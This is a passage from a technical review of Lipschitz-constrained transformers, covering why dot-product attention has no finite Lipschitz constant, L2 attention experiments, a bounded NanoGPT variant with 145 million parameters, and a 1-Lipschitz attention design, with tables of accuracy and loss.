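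The unconstrained network could do better because it is more accurate or because the Lipschitz bound is loose. To separate these explanations, Massena and colleagues applied both smoothing and the Lipschitz certificate to the same constrained network on a set of pet photographs. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs per image to beat the certificate at a radius of 0.1, compared with no more than 80 on Cityscapes. This suggests that most of the advantage on Cityscapes came from the unconstrained network's higher accuracy.

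### Why standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Massena and colleagues left out transformers because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and stores each token as a vector. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of linear functions of all the tokens. In dot-product attention, the standard kind, token i gives token j a weight proportional to

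exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d),

where the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are linear functions of the two tokens, and d is the number of entries in each.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Consider three tokens that are single numbers, x, s and −s. The layer replaces x with a weighted average of the three, where each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of x times that token. At x = 0, the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in x moves weight from −s to s, which shifts the average further when s is large. The slope of the output at x = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

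Real inputs are bounded, because pixel values have a maximum and a vocabulary is finite, so *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) says that restricting the inputs is not a significant limitation in practice. That is reasonable for a theorem that only needs a finite constant, but a certificate needs a small one, and Kim and colleagues point out that a bounded input range can still allow a huge constant. The range also differs from layer to layer, since it depends on the weights of earlier layers. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that for inputs in a fixed range, the constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds also grow with the size of the inputs.

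### Replacing the dot product with a distance

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which makes each attention weight proportional to exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d) and uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys. Distant tokens get almost no weight, so they barely change the average. If the weights in the three-token example are exp(−(x − token)²), the slope at x = 0 stays below 1.7 however large s is. The layer has a finite Lipschitz constant even when its inputs are unbounded, although the Euclidean bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

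The experiment compared the two kinds of attention in transformers of equal depth that predicted the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. A third version divided the L2 attention by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which made the constant at most 1. The table shows the test loss (lower is better) at a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention | L2 attention divided by its bound |
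|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 12 | Failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | Failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

At eight layers, L2 attention performs almost as well as standard attention, and most of the loss in performance comes from dividing by the Lipschitz bound. Adding layers recovers most of that loss, because the constrained versions still train when they are deep. A comparison at equal depth therefore overstates the loss for someone who can add layers, though the extra layers take more computation.

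In a separate series of experiments with tuned learning rates, Kim and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Switching from dot products to distances made little difference, but using the same matrix for queries and keys slightly worsened performance. Adding the lost parameters back elsewhere did not help, so the smaller parameter count alone doesn't explain the drop in performance.

None of these transformers has a useful certificate. Kim and colleagues constrained only the attention layers, to make them invertible, and left the rest of the network without a bound.

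### A language model with 145 million parameters

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, put a bound on the whole network. (This is the paper introduced earlier for its CIFAR-10 experiment, under an alternative title that ends in *Constants*.) They started from a heavily optimised version of NanoGPT, an open reproduction of the language model GPT-2, and made these changes:

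- They replaced each residual addition with a weighted average that gives the new block a weight of 1/24, since the network has 24 residual connections.
- They divided the dot products in attention by d instead of √d, and divided the layer's output by 3.
- They removed layer normalisation, which rescales each token and can amplify small differences, along with two other devices that stabilise training.
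- They divided the activation function by its steepest slope, 1.1289.
- After every training step, they limited the norm of each weight matrix to a chosen value σ.

Here, the size of a token is the root mean square of its entries, and the size of a change is the largest change to any one token. Measured this way, the modified attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its inputs have size at most 1. For larger inputs, the bound grows with the product of the sizes of two of the inputs.

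The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the next token of internet text.

| Limit σ on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the constrained language model is 18.2 points less accurate than the unconstrained one and gets almost 50% fewer predictions right. Its test loss of 5.05 is equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 for the unconstrained model's loss of 3.28. The constrained model matches the unconstrained one only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. When both train on the same amount of text, the smallest gap is 2.9 points.

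Newhouse and colleagues matched the scale of the models and most of the training procedure. But they removed some extra skip connections and learned scales from the original model, and added an attention layer, so the weight limits aren't the only possible cause of the gap. At this scale, they report no results for bounds between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, where a compromise like the one Chiron and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 might lie.

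A much smaller transformer, trained to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, did better. It had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and a test loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published unconstrained model. The comparison wasn't matched, because the constrained model had three layers and the unconstrained one had six, they used different optimisers, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned. The result shows that a shallow transformer can learn a small task under a tight bound, but the bound may still have reduced its accuracy.

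### Why a bound of 10²⁶⁴ certifies nothing

With a Lipschitz constant of 10²⁶⁴, a margin of 10 certifies a radius below 10⁻²⁶³. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate doesn't cover any input change that this arithmetic can represent.

The bound is so large partly because attention's bound grows with token size. With σ = 16, two matrices in an attention block can each enlarge a token 16-fold. After averaging, the block can enlarge it by a factor of up to 23/24 + 256/24, or 11.6. The other blocks have a similar limit, so over 24 connections the limit on token size reaches about 10²⁵. Attention's bound contains the product of two such sizes, and the bounds of successive layers multiply. In practice the tokens stay small. The largest entry Newhouse and colleagues found in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The true Lipschitz constant near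 real text may therefore be much smaller, but a certificate requires a proven bound.

Even the bound of 10 is too large to certify that a prediction stays the same when one word is replaced by an unrelated one. The model represents each input token by a vector of size 1, so replacing it with a perpendicular one is a change of size 1.41. The bound allows the scores to change by 14.1 in response. But the scores can't exceed a size of 8, because the last layer multiplies a vector of size at most 1 by at most 8, so no margin between them is large enough to guarantee the same prediction. Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy for their language models, so the 18.2-point gap doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a useful certificate either.

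The modified model trained stably with the weight limits but diverged without them. On the same batch, the largest entry was 148,480 in the original model and 160 in the constrained one. Smaller values might allow less precise arithmetic, which takes less compute, though Newhouse and colleagues haven't tested this. Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

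### Attention built to be 1-Lipschitz

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed an attention layer that subtracts the weighted average from the token:

x − η Σⱼ wⱼAyⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(x·Ayⱼ).

Here x is the token to update, the other tokens yⱼ form its context, and A is a learned matrix. The derivative with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the weighted covariance of the vectors Ayⱼ. In ordinary attention this covariance makes the slope grow without limit. This layer subtracts it instead, and if η is at most 2 divided by the largest possible ‖Ay‖², every eigenvalue of the derivative lies between −1 and 1. The layer is then 1-Lipschitz in x for a fixed context, however many tokens there are.

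Furuya and colleagues proved that transformers built from such layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in x and has a limited slope in the context. They trained no networks, so their work doesn't measure the accuracy gap. The constant of 1 covers only changes to x. For changes to the context, the transformer has a finite constant that depends on its depth and on the range of its inputs. An attacker who alters an image or a text can change both x and the context, so a certificate would need both constants. They add that the permitted η depends on the range of inputs to each layer, which is hard to estimate precisely.
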